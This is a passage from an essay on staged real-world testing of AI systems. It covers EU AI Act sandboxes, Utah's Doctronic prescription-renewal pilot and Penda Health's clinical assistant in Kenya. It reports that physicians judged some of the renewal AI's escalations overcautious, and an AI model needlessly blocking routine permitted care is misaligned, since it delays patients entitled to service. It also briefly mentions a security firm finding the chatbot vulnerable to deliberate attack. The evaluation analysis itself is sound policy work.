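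| Damage to others | The company is liable | The company is liable |

Under the EU AI Act, a company agrees on a sandbox plan with the national authority, which guides and supervises it for a limited time. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot adequately reduce. Afterwards, the company can use the documents from the sandbox as evidence that it complies with the Act.

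The protection from fines gives companies less reason to hide their problems from the authority. But they must still compensate people they harm. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports a criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining. Removing it would leave the losses from a failed test with the people harmed, who have much less control over the test than the developer does.

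Article 59 lets companies reuse some personal data collected for other reasons to develop AI in a sandbox for certain public purposes. This processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data it is, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. A hospital's old records could therefore help show whether a diagnostic system is accurate, but the system could not change those patients' treatment. This resembles shadow mode, and likewise can't reveal failures that occur only when people act on the system's output.

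For tests outside a sandbox, Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a plan that describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Act's definition of the plan does not mention a result that would make the company stop. A careful company or authority could add a standard the system must meet before the trial continues, but one that wanted only to gather data could follow the definition without setting any.

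The one-year limit also prevents trials from finding many slow harms. A year might be long enough to count how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, but too short to see whether managers who rely on it gradually lose the ability to judge applicants themselves. The limit does stop a company from keeping an unfinished product in use indefinitely by calling it a test.

Companies must register these tests, but only the Commission and the national authorities that police the market can see the entries unless the company agrees to publish them. Public registries of drug trials let researchers notice when a company announces a trial and never reports the result. Without a similar public registry for AI tests, outsiders will struggle to tell how many went badly.

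Participants must give informed consent before the test begins. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must first give them clear and concise information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement is the exception, because asking for consent may make the test impossible. In that case, the test and its outcome must have no negative effect on participants, and the organisers must delete their personal data afterwards. Those conditions rule out using the system's mistakes as grounds to stop or arrest someone. The Act defines a test's "subjects" as people who participate in it, so it is less clear how the rules apply to bystanders.

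Finally, someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, an employer can put the person back on the list, but this only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the job is filled.

### Wider testing since July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* changed these rules in July 2026. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in other products that have their own safety laws, such as cars, trains and aircraft.

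Article 60a adopts many of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. This removes a safeguard from the tests in which mistakes may be hardest to undo, though the omission is understandable because a collision cannot be reversed. The amended law does require a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The company and the authority must also agree on a plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement. The safety of these tests will depend heavily on each country's own framework.

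The amendment also moved the deadline for each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, either alone or with other states, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, may also open a sandbox for certain systems that it supervises, including many made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on.

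Governments needed the extension because few had a sandbox ready. Tristan Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by Ahern that found a working sandbox only in Spain. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had not announced their plans. In May 2026 still only one was operating, according to The Regulatory Review. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has run a pilot project that simulated a sandbox, which it lists on its page *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

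Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, the Spanish authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on this experience. Such guidelines can help companies that never took part, but a developer building a similar system would also benefit from knowing how those 12 had failed and how the failures were found.

The Act provides a way to publish some of this. National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, covering good practice, incidents and lessons learned. If these reports describe failures in enough detail, they could fill the gap in the evidence from British finance. Only one sandbox is operating, which is too few to judge whether they will.

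The delay also leaves little time for sandboxes to help companies prepare for the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company could use it for only four months before those duties applied. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

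Marcelin also warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others, and that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. That would make results harder to interpret, because a clean record from an authority that rarely checks is weaker evidence than one from an authority that checks every case.

### The September 2026 proposal

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. According to the Commission's press release, which appears on Europalov's page about the proposal (2026), it would give member states common principles for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The recommendation would not be binding and would not replace the AI Act's rules.

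Member states agreed on the text within three months. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that the text asks governments to set clear conditions on who may join, who is liable and how a product leaves the sandbox for the market. It also asks for a way to halt an experiment that is failing or looks dangerous, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results. These measures would bring sandboxes closer to proper trials, although governments may ignore them.

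The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes, which financial regulators have tried with little success. An international network of regulators opened applications for cross-border tests in October 2020 and received 38. Allen recounts that nine firms passed the assessment, which required them to meet the requirements of every country where they wanted to operate, and only two reached live testing. The network has not run a second group. Cross-border trials could be valuable because a result from several countries is better evidence about wider use than a result from one, but the regulators would have to agree on what to test and who could stop a trial.

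### A test or a form of deregulation

The Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* (2026) describes sandboxes as temporary frameworks for experiment, which may include limited exemptions from existing rules but must keep appropriate safeguards. The Commission denies that they are a way to deregulate. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the proposal "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". Both descriptions can be right, because a temporary exemption might show that a rule protects nobody, which would give lawmakers good reason to repeal it.

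The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe argues for sandboxes in an article that Allen quotes at length. Legislation on AI is slow to pass and hard to revise, and the EU's own law was proposed before ChatGPT was released. A sandbox can adapt more quickly, expose risks in a controlled setting, and bring companies and regulators together to write better rules.

Allen replies that the rules a sandbox relaxes often exist to protect people, and that supporters too readily assume the new products are worth the added risk. In finance, some firms have profited more from escaping consumer protection rules than from any technical advantage. Allen is also sceptical of generative AI, partly because of its factual errors. Some of the examples, such as a model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", are now badly out of date. The argument about sandboxes doesn't depend on them, because even a highly capable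 system can harm people when a company is allowed to ignore the rules that protect them.

Canada's experience also gives some reason to doubt that sandboxes are temporary. Sarro found that regulators kept using their sandbox arrangements to oversee crypto platforms long after the platforms had nominally left. An exemption can become hard to end once many customers rely on the company that holds it, much as Collingridge feared for technologies in general.

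The dispute is sharper in the United States, where some proposals rely more heavily on waivers. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations through a programme run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them. A waiver would last two years and be renewable for up to ten years in total. The office would report to Congress on the waivers it granted, which could help lawmakers find rules that need changing.

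Supporters can fairly argue that some federal rules assume a human is doing the work, and that companies need a legal way to show that a rule is obsolete. State governments have had the same idea. Utah, for example, has relaxed rules to let an AI system renew prescriptions. But a ten-year exemption is much longer than any ordinary trial needs, and long enough for a company to build a business on it. Under the EU's rules, a test outside a sandbox must end within a year.

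A regulator could still use a waiver to test a rule. The regulator would have to decide beforehand what harm the rule was meant to prevent, measure that harm among customers of companies with and without the waiver, and restore the rule if the harm increased. Choosing the companies at random from among suitable applicants would make the comparison much stronger. If the regulator picked the most promising applicants and supervised them closely, it would learn little from a good result about what would happen if every company were exempt from the rule.

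## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals, according to MedCity News (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup that also runs an online clinic. Renewal is a fairly modest first task because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose. The plan is to move in steps from full review by physicians to spot checks. The state has published the contract, so anyone can compare the plan with what followed.

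### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed contract, despite its title. It dates from October 2025, and its parties are Doctronic, the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing. The legislature created the AI office in 2024, and the office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. The Division of Professional Licensing enforces the rules on who may practise medicine.

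The division agreed that, for 12 months, it would not treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians for acting as the named prescriber for patients they have never dealt with, and it eased some rules for telehealth providers. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and injured patients can still sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

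The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions, and asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the order goes to the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complex, the information conflicts or something looks unsafe, the system must pass the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a physician at any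 point. Pharmacists can see that an order came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported that at launch Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI did not clear.

The patient's own doctor takes no part in the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor, although it sends the data to Surescripts, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A doctor who allowed only a few refills so that the patient would come back for a check-up might not learn that the patient had got the drug another way.

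### Three phases without a pass mark

The contract raises the system's independence much as a drug trial raises the dose.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and outcomes |

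The contract lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, how often orders reach the pharmacy, and later how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it doesn't set a required level for any of them. For one benchmark, the share of requests that the AI approves, it isn't obvious whether higher or lower is better. A high share might mean that few patients face needless delays, or that the system is missing problems.

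The state can stop the trial by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason. But there is no pass mark, so officials decide whether to move to the next stage by judging results they have already seen.

Under the signed contract, phase one covers 250 patients in all. Medical Economics instead reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, repeated this. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as it stood in October 2026, each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

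This is an improvement because, under the old rule, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners without a physician checking them first after 250 patients had renewed allergy and blood pressure tablets. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the state uses these classes as its groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups have advanced.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published in August 2026, reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. The contract requires physicians to review all of them, and the office lists no later change to that requirement. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three. The difference matters because a fault that affected 1 patient in 200 would have about a 60% chance of being missed in a sample of 100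 patients, but less than a 1% chance of being missed in a review of all 1,000.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In total, at least one physician agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians agreed that 69% of these needed more information. They considered the AI overcautious in escalating the other 31%.

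For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician did not agree, the second did | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

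*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable". The disagreements tend toward the safer error, since an overcautious escalation means a telehealth appointment for the patient, whereas a wrong renewal could be far worse. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI office also welcomed the caution and wrote that it was not "rushing" to reduce it.

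Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89% to 93%. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, but this is only weak evidence of slow recruitment because the state also had to approve the move to phase two and had changed the rule for that move.

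The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not know that anything was missing. The 97% agreement rate also reflects a second physician's review of only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. This review could only raise the rate, while reviewing the cases in which they agreed might have lowered it.

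State officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*. If so, much of the 9% disagreement may be ordinary variation among doctors. To test this properly, two physicians would have to judge the same randomly selected cases separately, without seeing the AI's answer.

Even perfect agreement between the AI and physicians would not show that patients did well. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since their last blood test, but the patient feels fine and answers every question honestly. The AI recommends renewal and the physician agrees. The trial would count this as a success even though the drug was slowly building up in the patient's body. Finding such cases requires following patients for months and counting side effects, missed doses and hospital visits. A comparison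 group who renewed in the usual way would show whether the AI did better or worse than busy clinics. The contract requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes that it "becomes aware" of and includes a yearly review of outcomes, but it does not include a comparison group.

The state has begun an independent evaluation, including checks on the data that Doctronic reports. Neither the slides nor the *Frequently Asked Questions* contains any findings from it.

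### What a clean record would rule out

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated the risk in cases where its system and physicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

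By the rule of three, finding no serious harm in 250 patients would still be compatible with a rate of serious harm of up to about 1.2%. If phase two also passed without serious harm, the combined 1,250 patients would lower that bound to about 0.24%, or 240 patients in every 100,000.

Even those bounds are too favorable to the AI. In phase one, physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so a clean record would reflect both the AI's decisions and the physicians' checks. The AI would send orders alone only in phase two, and a clean record among those 1,000 patients would give a bound of 0.3%. Some harms, such as a stroke after a badly judged renewal, could also be mistaken for ordinary illness, as with rofecoxib.

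Phase three would have many more patients, but physicians would check only a small share of their renewals. If the system made a certain mistake once in 1,000 renewals, it would have to process about 30,000 renewals for a 10% sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. With a 5% sample, it would have to process about 60,000.

The system may also change during the trial. The contract provides for regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and for training it further on clinical outcomes. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knew which escalations were overcautious. That might save many patients an appointment, but it might also let through some of the cases that the cautious version caught. The contract does not require Doctronic to restart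 the count after such a change.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, recommended in a letter that the AI office suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its letter argued that a renewal is a clinical decision. A doctor who renews a prescription can adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. The board warned that without this assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

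The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and says in a footnote that they should have agreed on it in a public meeting. The state mainly replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. The state invited the board to look at the pilot's data and help assess later proposals.

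The state had the better argument about suspension in April, because stopping phase one would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of data. But the board's concern applies much more strongly to the later phases, in which the pharmacy receives the order before any physician has seen it. The state's plan to require "consistent safety" before those phases begin is less reassuring because the contract sets no figure for it.

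The board was also right that consultation matters. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that members had been told they had no say. According to the newspaper, five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. In May the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

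Relations then improved. On 18 June, board members discussed forming a group to work with the AI office (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). One member, James Sutton, pointed out that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to. The board has since set up the group, and new clinical proposals now go to it before the state approves them.

### Problems that outsiders found

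Some of the pilot's most useful corrections came from people who read the published documents. Clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and removed several riskier medicines, but flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, stayed on it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then publicly questioned why the list included flecainide and other drugs, and the Utah Office of AI Policy proposed removing flecainide in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. The state has since removed both flecainide and the headache medicine that contains butalbital, a sedative.

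The memorandum proposed more safeguards for drugs that the system could still renew. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the system would ask about bruising, other signs of bleeding and planned operations, and would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days.

The memorandum's main subject was missing medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient obtained a drug, but not their latest kidney test or a hospital's reason for stopping the drug. The office considered three options:

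- Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record, or else have the patient attend a free telehealth appointment.
- Recommend these steps to every patient, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the recommendation. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor. The office also pointed out that ordinary care often works without full records. Clinics approve renewals from long queues, telehealth doctors often lack a new patient's history, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without a prescriber's permission.

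That comparison is partly fair, since the alternative to Doctronic is seldom a doctor with unlimited time and complete records. But the memorandum acknowledges that missing records matter most for long-term illness, the pilot's main use. Its other argument was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list included blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and a few pages later the memorandum asks for current laboratory results before the system renews either. For these drugs at least, the case for a strict requirement looks stronger than the memorandum acknowledges.

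In March, the AI security company Mindgard published a report on flaws in a Doctronic chatbot. The state acknowledges on its page that such testing revealed possible vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, but concludes that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block orders for controlled substances. This answers part of the concern, but a pilot's typical users are honest patients renewing their usual medication, and their cases reveal little about how the system handles someone trying to deceive it. The identity check, the photograph and the fixed drug list all limit what an attacker could gain, but the agreement rates from phase one do not measure how well these safeguards work.

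### What patients are told

Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, explain that the patient is talking to generative AI, describe how it will use and share their data, and tell them how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge receiving this information. Doctronic also states in its proposal, which is part of the contract, that patients will receive notice of the programme and consent to take part.

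The contract does not require disclosure of several things that consent to medical research would normally cover: the study's purpose, its foreseeable risks, the alternatives and what happens if the participant is injured. A patient could acknowledge every required disclosure without learning whether a physician will check the renewal before the pharmacy fills it, or that the state is still finding out how safe the system is. The promised notice may explain some of this, but the contract does not specify its contents. The contract also does not provide for review by a research ethics committee.

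People renew prescriptions online every day without signing research forms, but the state itself calls these agreements controlled tests. Patients can easily leave the pilot by asking for a physician, which is a real strength. They have more reason to ask if they know that no physician will otherwise look at their case in time, and two more sentences on the screen would be enough to tell them.

Doctronic's terms of service could have discouraged patients who read them from suing, even though the company's contract with the state preserved their right to do so. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and now forbids companies in its programme to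 disclaim liability for medical harm so broadly.

### The pilot in late 2026 and its successors

In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, but in August the pilot was still in phase one. Its first 12 months ended in October, but they were counted from the signing of the contract, so the service was live for only about nine of them. The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office has to decide on any continuation, and records neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

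The wider programme has grown anyway. A second company, Legion Health, has a renewal pilot. In October the state added three more pilots, for prescription renewals, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually work without human review.

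The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its system diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug. In March, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor since listed among the state's healthcare AI advisers, warned about this kind of expansion. TechTarget reports her concern that once an AI tool is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. Utah did, however, review Nolla's proposal separately and limit the pilot to adults with milder acne and to treatments applied to the skin.

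It also wrote a much better stage gate. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only after hundreds of cases in which the physicians and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time and the system never missed a condition that should have made it stop. A serious adverse event would return the pilot to full review.

Doctronic's early results show why such a rule also has to define agreement. The first physician agreed with the system 91% of the time, which would fail a 95% test. If either physician's approval was enough, the figure would be 97%, which would pass. If both had to approve independently, it might be lower than 91%.

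About 40 further proposals were awaiting evaluation, according to the slides for the medical board. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona. The law firm Hooper Lundy says disputes like the one in Utah could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have sandboxes, because those states have not settled who oversees AI tools used in patient care.

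## A clinical assistant introduced in steps in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had a comparison group when it introduced a tool called AI Consult, unlike Utah's prescription pilot. A separate randomised trial followed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction step by step.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain. AI Consult checks the officer's notes for mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. It does not talk to patients and cannot order tests or prescribe drugs.

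### The first version and its safety audit

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to request advice, and a language model from OpenAI read the notes and replied. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too few notes to judge. Of the other 99, 85 scored 4 or 5 and 14 scored a neutral 3. The team found no harmful advice.

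By the rule of three, finding no harmful advice in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

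Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because if the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find no such cases only about once in 3,000 attempts. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, and Penda's team was judging its own product. But the panel may have been too strict. It rated only 37 cases (2.5%) as major concerns, and at that rate an audit of 99 cases would find none about 8% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues add that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. The panel also read only the longest of several kinds of advice the tool could give.

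Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC", a note that a patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

More worryingly, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the helpful ones. This may be partly because harmful advice sometimes supported a mistake already in the notes, so clinicians could follow it without changing anything.

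Many clinicians did not ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the assistant rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when they felt sure of a case. Unreliable internet connections also delayed its replies.

### How the second version interrupts

The second version, introduced in January 2025, doesn't wait for a request. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and returns one of three colours:

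- Green, a tick, means that the tool found no problem.
- Yellow, a ringing bell, marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red, a pop-up window, marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician may still leave the plan unchanged. The final decision is always theirs.

Penda tested early designs before launch, and the problems it found shaped much of the tool's design. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, acknowledging a red warning set off a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red warning, and so on. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was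 coming.

### What live use revealed

On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half it ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. The first month was an induction period, in which clinicians got used to the tool and engineers kept repairing it.

| Failure | How Penda found it | Correction |
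|---|---|---|
| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Staff sat with clinicians at every clinic | Engineers rewrote the code, bringing the average reply to under three seconds |
| Warnings asked for tests the clinics didn't have, or for questions clinicians didn't normally ask | Surveys and online meetings with clinicians | Penda rewrote the model's instructions and changed the thresholds |
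| Clinicians left red warnings unaddressed | Comparison with the shadow-mode group | Coaching, and a personal score for each clinician |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine | Conversations during coaching | Coaches asked them to write notes during the visit |

Alert fatigue was a danger throughout. To see whether clinicians were acting on the warnings, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. At the start this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Without the shadow-mode group for comparison, Penda could not have known this, and a manager might have thought the tool was working because most visits ended without a red warning.

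From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and Penda told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching did not reach everyone. Among the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved, the share rose again towards the end.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period after the tool issued several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them. Red warnings did not always appear on the screen at that point, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool produced red warnings in shadow mode, where no clinician could see them. Korom and colleagues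 report that reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

Shadow mode protects patients from a tool's bad advice, but it also keeps good advice from reaching them. Once a tool has passed its early checks, organisers could have a doctor monitor the most severe hidden warnings and step in when necessary. This would make the comparison less reliable, but that seems acceptable when a warning concerns a child who needs oxygen.

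Penda's criteria for moving between stages were also informal. The audit gave its leaders "the confidence" to go further, but the study describes no pass mark set beforehand. Google researchers recommend setting numerical thresholds for each phase, in a framework that includes shadow trials, pilots and staged rollouts (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*).

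### Clinicians with and without the tool

The comparison covered 15 clinics. Over the whole period, 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each of four parts of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

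| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month | Reduction from 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These reductions are relative. In absolute terms, the later figures work out to a fall from about 35% to 29% of visits for diagnostic errors, and from about 57% to 49% for treatment errors. In the induction month, both reductions were small enough to be due to chance, and if Penda had stopped there, it might have concluded that the tool didn't work. But the later figures reflect the tool and the coaching together, so a clinic that bought only the software should not expect the same reductions.

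An error rate of 57% also suggests a demanding standard. Raters could mark a visit down for missing advice to the patient as well as for a wrong drug, and they often disagreed. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up. What patients do after a visit may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they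 wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the group without it. The tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases, but in three it had missed a problem, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. The reports are useful evidence, but they include a harm only if somebody connected it with the visit and reported it. Consultations also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

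OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded rating make it hard for a sponsor to bias the result directly, but the sponsor can still influence what the study measures and which findings are presented first. The main outcome here was the quality of the notes, which the tool is designed to check. OpenAI's own models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed a 19–22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model.

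### Better notes and healthier patients

A study in Nigeria gives more reason to doubt ratings based on notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assistant with community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker interviewed a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

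The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones.

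Someone who reads only the notes can't see a symptom that the health worker missed, so a fuller and more consistent note looks like better care. The same could have happened in Nairobi. But Penda's clinical officers have different training from the Nigerian health workers, and Penda spent months fitting its tool to their work, so the Nigerian result doesn't show that only the notes improved in Nairobi.

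A randomised trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025, while the first comparison was still running. Recruitment began on 22 April, four days after that comparison ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

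The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjustment for this and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped.

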